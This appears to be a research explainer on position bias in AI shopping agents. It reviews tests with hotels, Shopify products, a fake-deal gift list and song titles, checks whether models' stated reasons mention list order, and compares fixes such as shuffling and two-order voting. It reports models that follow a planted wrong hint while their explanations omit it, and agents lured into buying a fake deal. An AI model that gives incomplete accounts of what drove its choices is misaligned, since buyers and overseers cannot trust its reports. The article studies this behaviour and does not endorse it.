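In the main test, the cards identified hotels by name and the models answered with a name, so a preference for the letter A is unlikely to explain the main result. The failed test did not show how much adding letters would change that result.

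Two of the study's three authors work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also provided the computing resources. This is a reason to repeat the study independently, although the company has no obvious interest in making the position effect look small.

The random features probably matter more. There are nine combinations of price and rating, so the chance that at least one of five hotels has both the lowest price and the highest rating is:

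1 − (8/9)⁵ ≈ 45%

In many of the sets, a model could find an excellent hotel wherever it was listed, so the average effect of position across all the sets will be smaller than the effect among closely matched hotels.

### Twenty products from Shopify's catalogue

Search Engine Journal's October 2026 test used real search results. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 the top 20 products from each of eight skincare searches, ten times in the catalogue's order and ten times in reverse. The request was only the search words, such as "mineral sunscreen SPF 50". The tester counted how often each model picked the catalogue's top-ranked product, which came last in the reversed list.

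The intervals below treat every pick as an independent observation.

| Model | Picked when first | Picked when last | Order gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 80 | 11 of 80 | 21 points | 8 to 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 of 80 | 11 of 80 | 5 points | −6 to 16 |

Haiku's drop is too large to be explained by chance variation in the repeated picks. Sonnet's drop could be due to chance, and its true gap could be zero or as large as 16 points.

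These intervals apply only to the eight lists in the test, and the effect varied a lot between searches. All three models almost stopped picking the sunscreen when it moved to last place, and Haiku and Opus did the same with a lip balm. If those two searches accounted for Haiku's whole fall of 17 picks, its order gap would be 85 points in each of them and zero in the other six. Treating each search as one observation would then give a standard error of about 14 points and a 95% interval from −12 to 54.

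The test shows that reversing a list of 20 products can change which one Haiku buys, but it gives only a vague idea of how often this would happen with other products.

Reversing the list moved the top product, but it also moved the product's rivals and changed the product's number from 1 to 20, so the test can't show which of these changes reduced its sales.

The same article reports 900 picks from six other searches, for products such as coffee beans and backpacks, with each list always in the catalogue's order. Haiku picked the first product 8% of the time, Opus 20% and Sonnet never. Random picking would have chosen it 5% of the time. Coming first didn't help a product much when the models had a strong favourite elsewhere in the list. On average across the searches, Sonnet picked its favourite product 94% of the time, Opus 89% and Haiku 67%. Haiku's weaker preference may be why the reversal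 affected it more than Sonnet, though the reversal test used different searches.

### Ten gifts, one of them a fake deal

Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* gives the counts behind the fake-deal result described at the start. Nine models shopped for Christmas presents from lists of ten products, and the order changed on every trial so that each listing came first equally often. The models bought the fake in 209 of 324 trials (64.5%) when it came first, and in 993 of 2,915 (34.1%) when it was anywhere else. The difference is about 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 if the trials are independent.

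Here too, the average combines very different models. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trials, so position had no visible effect on it. Together, the other eight models bought the fake about 73% of the time when it came first and 38% when it didn't.

This effect is large even though the listings were far from identical. The fake could have been either the best buy or a trap, and if a model can't determine which, position may influence its choice as much as it would between two equal staplers. The test covered more models and trials than the Shopify one, but every trial involved the same type of unusual product, so it shows only that position can matter a lot in a list of ten.

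### Forty-eight songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* used the longest lists and found hardly any position effect. Each agent was a model playing a person with a given age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw 48 song titles and picked four whose lyrics it wanted to read. In the relevant condition, each agent saw the titles in a new random order and saw nothing about other agents' choices.

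Each model ran as 1,440 agents and made 5,760 picks, or about 120 for each place in the list. An unbiased model should give the first 12 places a quarter of its picks, and chance would rarely move that share by much more than a percentage point. Eleven of the 13 models spread their picks about evenly. The other two, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, picked modestly more often from the top of the list.

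The researchers compared the models with people in the Music Lab, an earlier online experiment in which participants also chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. The people favored songs near the top much more strongly than the models did, which the researchers attribute to the effort of exploring all 48.

The comparison is informative but not exact, because people heard the songs and could sample any number of them, while the models read titles and had to choose exactly four. The human result may also be mostly due to people not looking at the whole list, rather than favouring early songs among those they considered.

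Agents can also choose songs without relying on position more easily than they can choose between matched products. An agent playing a jazz fan can look for titles that sound like jazz. The models recommended certain songs more often than others even when they couldn't see each other's choices. On the Gini scale, where 0 means every song is equally popular and higher values mean a few songs dominate, the models' recommendations averaged 0.446, while people's downloads scored 0.187. If a model's agents keep choosing the same titles wherever they appear, their picks will spread evenly across the positions in the list.

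### Five options with one best answer

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether position can stop a model from picking the best option. For shopping, they built sets of about five products in which one product met all of the buyer's requirements and each of the others missed one requirement. They moved one of the weaker products to the first or last place. The table shows the results for 200 sets, averaged over three runs.

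| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 87.5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 94.0% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 83.0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 0% |

The last column matters because the benchmark gives one figure for first and last place together. A model that favoured the top could pick the weaker product more often in some sets and less often in others, leaving accuracy the same. But hardly any choices changed, so few changes could have cancelled out. With only 200 sets and some randomness in the models' answers, changes this small are no evidence of a position effect.

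The same models also reviewed academic papers and job candidates. The largest effect was for GPT-4o on papers, where 8% of its choices changed and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

The models could still be led to choose the weaker products. When Tang and colleagues added a claim of high sales to one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 19.5 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 18.5. In these sets, where the products differed by one requirement, a sales claim changed the models' choices but a change of position did not. This fits the near-tie pattern in the tests with two options.

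### Why percentage points mislead

The order gap shrinks as a list grows, even if the bias stays the same. Take an agent that gives the first slot a bonus of 0.9 in the logit, the bonus from the earlier example with two products. If all the products are equally appealing, their shares are:

| Products in the list | Share when first | Share in any other slot | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.1% | 28.9% | 42.2 points |
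| 5 | 38.1% | 15.5% | 22.6 points |
| 10 | 21.5% | 8.7% | 12.7 points |
| 20 | 11.5% | 4.7% | 6.8 points |
| 48 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0 points |

In every row, the agent is about two and a half times as likely to pick a product in the first slot as in any other. A tester who compared the order gaps would wrongly conclude that the bias had almost disappeared in the longest list.

A fairer comparison uses odds, the chance of being picked divided by the chance of not being picked. The next table shows how many times higher a product's odds are in first place than in a later place. The Shopify rows compare first place with last, and the other rows compare first place with the average of the later places. The row for eight products uses the text version of Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

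| Task | Items | Model | Odds when first, relative to later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 5 | Twelve models pooled | 1.2 |
| Hotels | 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.0 |
| Mock shop as text | 8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 |
| Mock shop as text | 8 | GPT-4.1 | 3.3 |
| Gifts with a fake deal | 10 | Nine models pooled | 3.5 |
| Skincare from Shopify | 20 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Skincare from Shopify | 20 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 |
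| Song titles | 48 | Most of 13 models | About 1 |

The effect doesn't decline steadily as the lists get longer. With five hotels it is small for most models, with eight or ten products it is large, and with 20 it is still large for one of the models. Measuring in percentage points doesn't alone explain the song result, because a bonus of 0.9 would have given the first position more than twice as many picks as each other position, a difference that would be easy to see.

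### Length, task or model?

Differences between models can't explain the whole pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in four of the tests. It nearly always chose the first of two identical products, but was not singled out for position bias among five hotels. It picked the top skincare product much less often when that product was listed last of 20, but spread its picks about evenly over 48 songs. Its position bias shrank, grew and shrank again as the lists got longer, which suggests that the task matters more than the length.

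A longer list could either weaken or strengthen the effect of position. It is more likely to contain one product that suits the buyer perfectly, which would weaken the effect. But it is also more likely to contain several, and the agent would then be choosing between close rivals, where position has the most influence. With the hotel audit's random prices and ratings, the chance that at least two hotels combine the lowest price with the highest rating is about 10% in a list of five and 67% in a list of 20.

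The most direct evidence on list length comes from a ranking test by Bito and colleagues, in which the overall ranking depended more on the order the items were listed in when the list was longer. But a shopping agent needs to pick only one product, and its top choice could stay the same even when the rest of the ranking changes.

To measure how list length affects the final choice, a tester could take two closely matched products and add clearly worse ones to make lists of 5, 10 and 20. One of the matched products would come first in some trials and in random later places in the rest. Any change in its odds ratio across list lengths would come from the length itself, because the number of strong options stays at two. A second version could add good products instead, to show how much of the effect in realistic long lists comes from having more closely matched options.

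## Checking whether the stated reasons mention position

An agent that buys stapler A from a list, but stapler H when the list is reversed, will usually give a sensible reason for each purchase. A buyer sees only one of these reasons, but a tester can collect both and check whether either mentions position, the only thing that changed.

The result is an acknowledgement rate, the share of stated reasons that name position as an influence on the pick. In the two shopping tests that looked for such reasons, the rate was zero or close to it. A low rate is also expected when position has no effect on a model's picks, so the rate means little without the size of the position effect.

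### Two true reasons and an unexplained switch

In an invented example, stapler A has 4.7 stars and costs $14, while stapler H has 4.6 stars and costs $12. The agent buys A "for its higher rating" when A is listed first, and H "for its lower price" when H is listed first. A has the higher rating and H the lower price in both orders, so neither fact can explain why the pick changed, although both may help explain why the agent preferred A and H to the other six staplers.

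Only the order and the model's ordinary randomness differed between the runs, and telling them apart takes repeats in the same order. With the 80/40 agent from the earlier example, one run in each order would produce two different picks 56% of the time:

(0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.56

But two runs in the same order would also differ, 32% of the time with A first and 48% with A second, or 40% on average. A tester who attributed every switch to position would therefore count many random switches as position effects.

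The order gap is a safer way to count the picks that depend on order. A's share falls by 40 points when it moves to second place, so order must determine at least 40 of every 100 picks, though nobody can tell which ones. If a model always makes the same pick from the same list, as most did in the hotel audit, one run in each order is enough to find the picks that changed.

The whole check has five steps:

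1. Show each choice set in two orders, and repeat each order about 20 times if the model's picks vary.
2. Ask for a pick and a reason, with the same wording every time.
3. Find the choice sets where a product's share changes by more than the repeats can explain.
4. Code the reasons in those sets for position, and do the same for sets where the picks stayed put.
5. Report the acknowledgement rate for each group next to the order gap.

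### Naming a slot and blaming it

An agent can mention a listing's position in its stated reason without saying that the position affected its choice. The codes in the table distinguish these cases, and the examples are invented.

| Code | Example | Acknowledges an influence? |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | "A has the highest rating." | No |
| Slot used as a name | "Option 3 has the highest rating." | No |
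| Position considered and dismissed | "H is at the bottom of the list, but it is still the best value." | No |
| Position given as the cause | "They are equally good, so I took the first one." | Yes |
| Ranking taken as a sign of quality | "It is the store's top result, so it is probably popular." | Yes |

The second row is the hardest to code automatically. In a sample record that Cherep and colleagues publish from their two-tab shop, the agent writes that it is "currently on Tab 1" and heads its notes "Tab 1 Product Information", but only to keep track of the pages. A search for the word "tab" would count this as a mention of position, and a careless summary could then report it as an admission that position influenced the choice.

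The last row, where the agent says it trusted the shop's ranking, needs its own code because a buyer might accept that reason. By contrast, "I took the first one" describes an arbitrary choice that always favors the same position.

Coders should not know which order the agent saw or whether its pick changed, since that could affect how they read an ambiguous reason. If a language model does the coding, it helps to require the model to justify its verdict with quotations from the agent's text, as Cherep and colleagues did. A person can then check the quotations quickly.

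Hand checks are weaker evidence than they seem when acknowledgements of position are rare. If someone reads 30 reasons that the software marked as having no acknowledgement and finds none, up to about one in ten of the reasons marked that way could still contain one. A sample with no acknowledgements also can't show whether the software would recognise one, but the tester can find out by adding a few invented acknowledgements to the reasons the software checks.

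### What the hotel reasons leave out

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* has the largest set of coded reasons. Each model named a hotel, then gave a reason in one or two sentences. The researchers ran a keyword search over 35,223 reasons to see which features each one mentioned. A cross-check using a language model from outside the test found that the same features came up most.

They then compared the features the models mentioned with the features that affected their choices. They measured a feature's importance as the largest difference it made to a hotel's chance of being picked, divided by the sum of these differences for all the features. The Spearman rank correlation between mentions and measured importance, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the models, with a median of about 0.69.

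The stated reasons are probably a fair guide to how rating and price affect the choices, as those figures suggest. But the correlation is a poor test of whether the reasons mention the effect of position. The table shows the measured importance of each feature, averaged over the models, and a hypothetical model whose reasons rank the other features correctly but never mention position.

| Feature | Measured importance | Measured rank | Rank in the invented model's reasons |
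|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 35.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Price | 33.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Eco-certification | 13.1% | 3 | 3 |
| Number of reviews | 9.4% | 4 | 4 |
| Place in the list | 4.1% | 5 | 8 |
| Chain or independent | 2.0% | 6 | 5 |
| Recent review | 1.7% | 7 | 6 |
| Management replies to reviews | 0.1% | 8 | 7 |

With n features, and d for the difference between a feature's two ranks, the correlation is:

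1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 12) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.86

So a model's stated reasons could omit position entirely and the model could still score 0.86, slightly above the best score in the audit. Even if position were the third strongest influence on the model's picks, omitting it would only lower the score to 0.64. Finding out whether the reasons mention position requires looking at the mentions themselves.

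Position came up in at most 0.7% of the stated reasons. The number of reviews was also rarely mentioned, although it had more than twice as much influence as position. By contrast, one model mentioned the hotel chain's brand in 55% of its reasons, while brand accounted for only 2% of the measured importance across the models. The researchers conclude that position affects the models' choices without appearing in their stated reasons.

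That conclusion is much better supported for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the very large first-slot advantage, than for the rest. By the earlier estimate, Gemini picked the first hotel about 41% of the time, while a model with no position preference would have picked it 20% of the time. At least 21 of every 100 picks therefore depended on position, or roughly 630 of its 3,024 picks in the main test. If the 0.7% ceiling applies to each model separately, as the audit's model-by-model comparison implies, at most about 21 of Gemini's reasons mentioned position, or one for every 30 picks that depended on it.

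The other 11 models had an average first-slot advantage of about 0.8 points, which would account for fewer than one pick in every 100. If one of them had mentioned position in 0.7% of its reasons, that would have been about right. (Position may have affected more picks than this, in directions that cancelled out. The audit can't show whether it did, because it never gave a model the same five hotels in a different order.)

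The mentions that make up the 0.7% are the closest any model in these shopping tests came to citing position as a reason. They may not acknowledge that position affected the choice, because a keyword search can't tell "I chose the first hotel listed because it came first" from "the first hotel listed has the best rating".

### What the Shopify reasons leave out

Search Engine Journal's Shopify test did use matched orders. Each model had to give a product number and a one-sentence reason. No model mentioned position in its reason, even on the sunscreen and lip balm searches, where reversing the order had the clearest effect.

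The reasons the article quotes from its other searches would be true whatever order the products were listed in. For example, Haiku's stated reason for picking one coffee was that it "has the highest review count (24,398 reviews) with a 4.9/5 rating".

The reversal test produced 480 picks, but most would probably have been the same in either order, so the reasons given for those didn't need to mention position. Haiku picked the top product 17 fewer times in 80 when it was listed last, so at least 17 of its picks in the catalogue's order depended on that order. Zero acknowledgements in 17 picks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16% if the picks are independent. Most of the drop may have come from two searches, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result shows that Haiku can change its pick with the order without mentioning position, but not how often it would do so.

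### Explanations from the mock shops

In Allouah and colleagues' shop, the prompt requires the agent to give its main criteria, say how every product did on them, explain what made the chosen product superior and state any assumptions about the buyer. These explanations cover thousands of picks on shuffled pages, so they would be very good material for testing whether the agent mentions position.

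The researchers describe reading the explanations for a different purpose, in tests where one product was plainly the best and the agent picked another. They found three kinds of explanation, none of them about position. Some agents hadn't noticed the difference in price or rating. Others noticed it and chose a worse product without saying why. The rest gave a reason for rejecting the best one, such as that its lower price might be a display error or that they preferred the "standard price".

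The "standard price" reason only partly explains the agent's choice. In the test where one of eight identical listings cost 1% less, it explains why the agent rejected the cheaper listing, but not why it picked a particular one of the other seven. Those seven had the same product and price, so the choice among them must have depended on slot or chance. A tester who collects reasons in this set-up can therefore tell that they are incomplete without rearranging the listings, but would need to rearrange them to show that position affected the choice.

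Cherep and colleagues used GPT-4o to code their agents' reasoning on a large scale. It read each agent's thoughts and notes and recorded whether price, rating, the sales message or something else came up, and which of these decided the choice. There was no category for position, so an agent that wrote "I'll take the one I saw last" would have ended up under "other", together with every other unlisted reason.

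GPT-4o often used the code "other", which the researchers think may mean it misread some of the text. Overall, they find that the features agents mention match the features that affect their choices. This can't be true of every model once position is included. GPT-4.1 Nano's order gap was around 90 points, and price, rating and sales messages had almost no measurable effect on its choices. If it discussed price and ratings in its notes, as the instructions encourage, it was describing things that hardly influenced what it bought. Adding a code for position and rerunning the analysis on the existing records would show for all 17 models whether the stated reasons mention position.

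Buecheler and colleagues have no stated reasons to classify, because their prompt accepts only one-word answers. Asking for a reason would be especially useful in their test with two identical products. If a model always picks the first product, an accurate explanation would have to be something like "they are the same, so I picked the first". If the explanation instead cited the product's battery life, that reason would apply equally to the rejected product.

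### A medical test with almost nothing to admit

Researchers have compared models' explanations with the effect of answer order since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that the explanations left out the influence of reordered answers. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* and try something similar with the newer models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

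The researchers gave a model 100 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Before each question, they showed it three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, though the correct answer to the question itself was not B. If the examples taught the model to favour B, it should have started choosing B incorrectly, and the researchers could then check whether its explanation gave the pattern as the reason.

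A pattern-matching program found no mention of position in any explanation, and a hand check of 30 outputs gave the same result. Quoted alone, this acknowledgement rate of zero would look like a striking example of models hiding what influenced them.

But the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. They got 8% to 14% of the questions wrong without the pattern, so ordinary mistakes could easily account for those few Bs. Accuracy rose by 1 to 10 points with the pattern present, and Afolabi and colleagues say the cue had minimal influence. With only one or two possible cases per model, a model that always reported the cue's influence would also have scored zero or close to it.

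The order of the answer options can affect how a model answers medical questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested a medical language model with the options in five different arrangements, and it gave the same answer in all five for only 23.4% of the questions. When the prompt included worked examples and asked for a direct answer, the model chose A for 76% of the questions, although A was correct for only 32.2%. A test of whether that model's stated reasons acknowledge position would have had many order-affected answers to check.

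In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that presented a wrong answer as correct. This experiment is more informative because the hint changed the models' answers. The table shows how often each model followed the hint and how often its explanation mentioned it.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
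| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

ChatGPT-5 and Gemini did not mention the hint, though it plainly changed their answers. Claude's 51% mention rate shows that a model can mention an outside influence without being asked. Claude may have rejected the hint in some of those cases, so a code for "considered and dismissed" is useful.

A hint is also much easier for a model to report than a listing's position, because the hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model can repeat. A list of staplers contains no statement that the first one should be favored.

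### Does longer reasoning reveal more?

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which is where we might expect any mention of position to appear. The evidence is thin and mostly about other influences. Afolabi and colleagues describe a medical benchmark by Ji and colleagues (2025) that measures whether models acknowledge misleading hints in their reasoning, which is easier than acknowledging the influence of order. No model on the benchmark both performed well and was safe, where safety includes being open about the hints.

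*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that reasoning before choosing can increase position bias. The paper suggests that the model may lean towards an option because of its position and then produce arguments for it, which make the final choice firmer. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit others, such as reasoning making every choice more decisive.

It is also unclear how much, if at all, a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Afolabi and colleagues took each step of a model's explanation, blanked out the part of the question that step relied on, and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The other steps may still have mattered, because an answer can rest on several facts and stay the same when any one of them is removed.

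A shopping version of this test would be easy to run. If the agent says it chose stapler A for its 4.7 stars, the tester can lower the rating to 4.5, keep the order the same, and see whether the agent still chooses A. This tests the stated reason, while the matched orders test whether position was a reason the agent left out.

### Innocent explanations for silence

A one-sentence reason leaves out nearly everything, so it might omit position for lack of space. This is a fair objection to the Shopify result and, to a lesser extent, the hotel result. It would be more convincing if the short reasons mentioned only the most important influences, but in the hotel audit they also mentioned the brand, which wasn't one of them. The Shopify reasons could also be quite specific. Haiku picked one water bottle 45 times in 50 and quoted its review count of 447,221 every time. Length doesn't explain the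 hint results either. Claude was the only model with a set limit on reply length, 300 tokens (roughly 200 words), and it mentioned the hint most.

A reason can also be true and relevant but incomplete. The best evidence for this comes from the flawed study designs in *Tampered ML*. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in just one of the two orders, it usually identified the flaw. In the same situation, the other more capable models did so more than 86% of the time, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 75.7% of the time.

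Those explanations cited a real flaw, which was a good reason to reject the design. It was an equally good reason when the order was reversed, but the same model then chose the flawed design. The flaw therefore justifies choosing the sound design, but position helps explain why the model chose it in only one of the two orders. A shopping agent that cites "4.7 stars" may well be giving the same sort of reason. Calling that reason a lie would require evidence that the model represented the real cause and withheld it. These tests don't check for that.

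The model may be unable to detect that position influenced its choice. Position seems to affect a model through how it weights different parts of the text as it processes them, and the model can't necessarily describe that process. In the hotel audit, the model gave its reason after its choice, so it was explaining a decision it had already written down, though asking for the reason first changed the measured effects by at most 0.8 points. If the model can't detect the influence, a tester can't judge its honesty from the fact that it doesn't mention position. The buyer still gets an explanation that omits position, whether or not the model could have included it.

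The remaining objection is that the agents were never asked about position. The hotel and Shopify prompts requested a reason for the pick, and Allouah and colleagues asked what made the chosen product "superior", which invites a list of its good points. A tester could instead ask the agent, after it has chosen, whether the order of the listings affected its choice. Asking earlier might change the pick.

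A direct question can produce false admissions as well as true ones. A model that has read a lot about position bias in language models may agree that it was probably affected, whatever happened in this case. Choice sets where the pick stayed the same when the order changed can help test whether these admissions are informative. Suppose the agent says yes in 60% of the sets where order changed its pick and 15% of the sets where it didn't. Its answers would then provide information about what influenced it. If it says yes 60% of the time in both groups, its admissions are uninformative, and the only way to find out whether order mattered is to shuffle the list and ask for another pick.

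## Reducing the effect and checking the repair

Telling an agent not to favour certain slots is the remedy that takes the least effort and computation. Other remedies require more from the buyer, or up to 25 model calls instead of one.

### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues told the agent in their mock shop to ignore a product's position and judge products only on their title, price, ratings, reviews and perhaps tags. Another version of the prompt added, "The user is price sensitive."

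The table gives the logit coefficient for a slot each model favoured under the standard prompt. The figure in brackets is the share of picks that slot would get if all eight products were equally appealing. Without a position effect, that share would be 50% for the top row and 12.5% for a single place in the list.

| Model and format | Slot | Standard prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
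|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, page | Top row | 1.250 (78%) | 1.039 (74%) | 0.602 (65%) |
| GPT-4.1, page | Top row | 1.076 (75%) | 0.977 (73%) | 0.616 (65%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, page | Top row | 0.659 (66%) | 0.420 (60%) | −0.206 (45%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, JSON list | 1st | 2.010 (30%) | 1.947 (35%) | 1.150 (21%) |
| GPT-4.1, JSON list | 1st | 1.078 (27%) | 0.743 (24%) | 0.044 (15%) |
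| Gemini 2.5 Flash, JSON list | 3rd | 0.677 (22%) | 0.514 (18%) | 0.265 (16%) |

The instruction to ignore position on the page made little difference to Claude or GPT-4.1. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change for either. But Claude's top-row coefficient fell by more than three times the standard error of the difference, so a small improvement looks real. Gemini improved more, as its top-row coefficient fell by about a third and its bias against the second column roughly halved.

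In the list, Claude's coefficient for first place barely changed, but the coefficients for the next few places fell by 0.2 to 0.4. First place therefore ended up with a larger share of the picks than before. Each coefficient compares a place with last place, so a tester who looked only at the coefficients would think the instruction had helped slightly.

A plain instruction may do so little because the model can't detect the influence it is supposed to set aside. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends such an instruction for models that judge other models' answers, along with making the judge write a detailed rationale before its verdict. The agents in the mock shop already had to explain their choices before buying, but position still had a large effect on what they picked.

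Warnings can work better against influences other than position. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to guard against bias and put the quality of the options first, its accuracy recovered by up to 21.0% under the most harmful biases they tested. But moving a product had hardly affected GPT-4o's shopping choices before the warning, so this result is not evidence that a warning repairs a position effect.

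### Giving the agent something to decide on

The sentence about price did much more, and it doesn't mention position at all. It probably works by breaking near-ties.

Take stapler A at $14 and stapler H at $12, equally appealing apart from price. They are in the same column, one in each row, and Claude Sonnet 4 must choose between them. The published coefficients imply these shares for A, the more expensive stapler:

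| Prompt | A in the top row | A in the bottom row | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 18% | 55 points |
| Ignore position | 68% | 21% | 47 points |
| Ignore position, price-sensitive user | 43% | 19% | 25 points |

Under the first two prompts, the agent usually picks whichever stapler is in the top row. When told that price matters, it usually picks the cheaper stapler from either row, but by a much smaller margin when that stapler is in the bottom row.

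The price-equivalents show the same change. With the standard prompt, the top row offset a price rise of 105% for Claude and 97% for GPT-4.1. With both additions to the prompt, it offset rises of 11% and 7%. For Gemini, the preference reversed, and the bottom row offset a rise of about 3%.

This remedy also changes what the buyer gets. For Claude, an extra 0.1 stars offset a 32% price rise with the standard prompt but less than 4% with the price sentence. The "Overall Pick" tag lost nearly all its influence on Claude and GPT-4.1. A buyer who wants a stapler that lasts shouldn't claim to be price-sensitive just to make the agent less biased.

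It would be better to state what the buyer wants in an order the agent can apply. "At least 4.5 stars, under $15, and the cheapest of those" leaves a tie only if two qualifying staplers share the lowest price. Ordinary software could apply that rule without a language model, and then the order of the listings would matter only in a tie.

The evidence for using criteria other than price comes from tests in which a colour, brand or budget ruled out all but one product, and the agents rarely chose a wrong product. Allouah and colleagues did not test cases where a buyer states two or three preferences and several products still fit. A preference for low prices also does not help an agent choose between two staplers that cost the same.

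### Shuffling the list

A developer whose agent receives product data as text can put the listings in a random order before the model reads them. This needs no extra model calls. It also takes control of the order away from the store, so a seller who paid for the top place gains nothing from it once the list reaches the agent.

Over many purchases, shuffling gives each seller an equal share of the good slots. The invented 80/40 agent picks A 80% of the time when A is first and 40% when A is second, so with shuffling it picks A 60% of the time, which is A's pooled share.

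Neither seller now has a lasting advantage from position. But the agent is still just as sensitive to order, so which stapler it picks for a single buyer can now depend on a random draw instead of the store's ranking. The buyer may not mind if the two staplers are equally good.

Shuffling works less well when one of the products is a bad buy. In the Christmas gift test, which varied the order, the models bought the fake deal about 37% of the time overall. That is much lower than the 64.5% rate when a dishonest seller held the top place, but more than a third of buyers would still get the fake.

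Shuffling also removes any information about quality that the store's ranking contained. If the store knows how often buyers return each stapler, the developer would do better to ask for the return rate as a labelled value than to let the model infer it from the order.

### Asking twice

The agent can compare two listings in both orders instead of choosing one order at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this rule for model judges, where a verdict stands if it is the same in both orders and the result is otherwise a tie.

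With the 80/40 agent, and assuming the two runs are independent:

both runs pick A = 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%

both runs pick B = 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%

the runs disagree = 100% − 32% − 12% = 56%

A judge can record a tie, but a shopping agent has to buy something or ask the buyer. More than half of these purchases would need a tie-break, so the choice of tie-break affects the outcome more than the vote does.

One bad tie-break is to keep the pick from the first run. That pick also stands when the runs agree, so the second run never changes what the agent buys. If A was listed first in the first run, A still gets 80%.

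Tossing a coin is fairer. A wins half of the disagreements, which brings its share to 32% + 28% = 60%, exactly what it got from a single run on a shuffled list. This holds for any two-product agent with independent runs. If p₁ is A's share when first and p₂ its share when second:

p₁p₂ + ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The second call therefore doesn't improve the average result if ties are broken at random, but it does identify the close decisions. The agent could settle these with a rule the buyer has agreed to in advance, such as choosing the cheaper product, the one with free returns or the one that arrives sooner. If B is cheaper and the rule is to choose the cheaper product, B gets 12% + 56% = 68% of the purchases. The agent could also show the buyer both products, but the buyer would then have to decide 56% of the purchases themselves.

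Running each order more often reduces the number of ties:

| Runs, half in each order | Majority for A | Majority for B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| 4 | 46% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 64% | 14% | 21% |

With enough runs, A would nearly always win, because the agent picks it more than half the time on average. This works only if the agent's picks vary. Most models in the hotel audit made the same pick every time they saw the same list, so extra runs in the same two orders would add nothing. An agent that always takes the first product has no preference between the two products, so it will tie however many times it is run.

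With more than two products, averaging over two orders may not be enough to cancel the effect of position. In the mock shop's eight-slot grid, reversing the order moves one product from the slot Claude Sonnet 4 picks most often, with 27.0% of picks, to a slot with 6.9%, for an average of 17%. The product in the top left corner moves from a slot with 11.5% to one with 4.5%, for an average of 8%. The first product would still get about twice the share of the second. A full rotation puts every product in every slot, but it takes eight calls.

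### Combining several rankings

Aggregation uses the agent's whole ranking from each run, not just the top pick as voting does. The developer shuffles the list, asks the model to rank everything, repeats this a few times and combines the rankings. A common method is the Borda count, which gives a product one point for each product ranked below it. If three runs rank the staplers A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B, A gets 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1.

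In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined rankings differently, by finding the central ranking closest to all the others. On sorting and text-search tasks, this improved scores by 7% to 18% for GPT-3.5 and by up to 34% to 52% for Mistral, which started from much weaker results. These tasks have right answers, so the gains show that the order of the list had been causing mistakes. But when two staplers are equally good, there is no true ranking for the method to recover.

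### Choosing one item at a time

Bito and colleagues break the ranking into smaller steps. Their method, Ranking via Iterative Selection (RISE), works as follows:

1. Give the model the buyer's history and all the candidates, and ask for exactly one recommendation.
2. Put that item at the top of the ranking and remove it from the candidates.
3. Ask again with the shorter list, and repeat until no candidates are left.

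With Llama 3.3 70B and lists of 30 films, agreement between the model's rankings of a list and of the same list reversed rose from 0.47 with ordinary prompting to 0.69. Reversing the list changed the relative order of about one pair of films in six, down from one in four. For 30 books, agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The model also found more of the films that users had rated highly, but fewer of the books. With 30 books, the share of users' favourites in the top five fell from 53% to 44%.

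Ranking 20 items takes 20 calls if the model selects one at a time. Selecting five at a time cuts this to four calls, but raises agreement for the films only from 0.55 to 0.61, compared with 0.72 for single selections.

RISE has a more basic limitation for a shopping agent that buys one product, because its first step is to ask for one item from the full list, as the agent already did. The later steps only determine second place and below, so the higher agreement scores don't show that the agent would buy the same stapler if the list were reversed. RISE could help make a stable shortlist, and the agent could then choose from it by comparing products in several orders, but the published scores don't measure the result of that final choice.

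### What the extra calls buy

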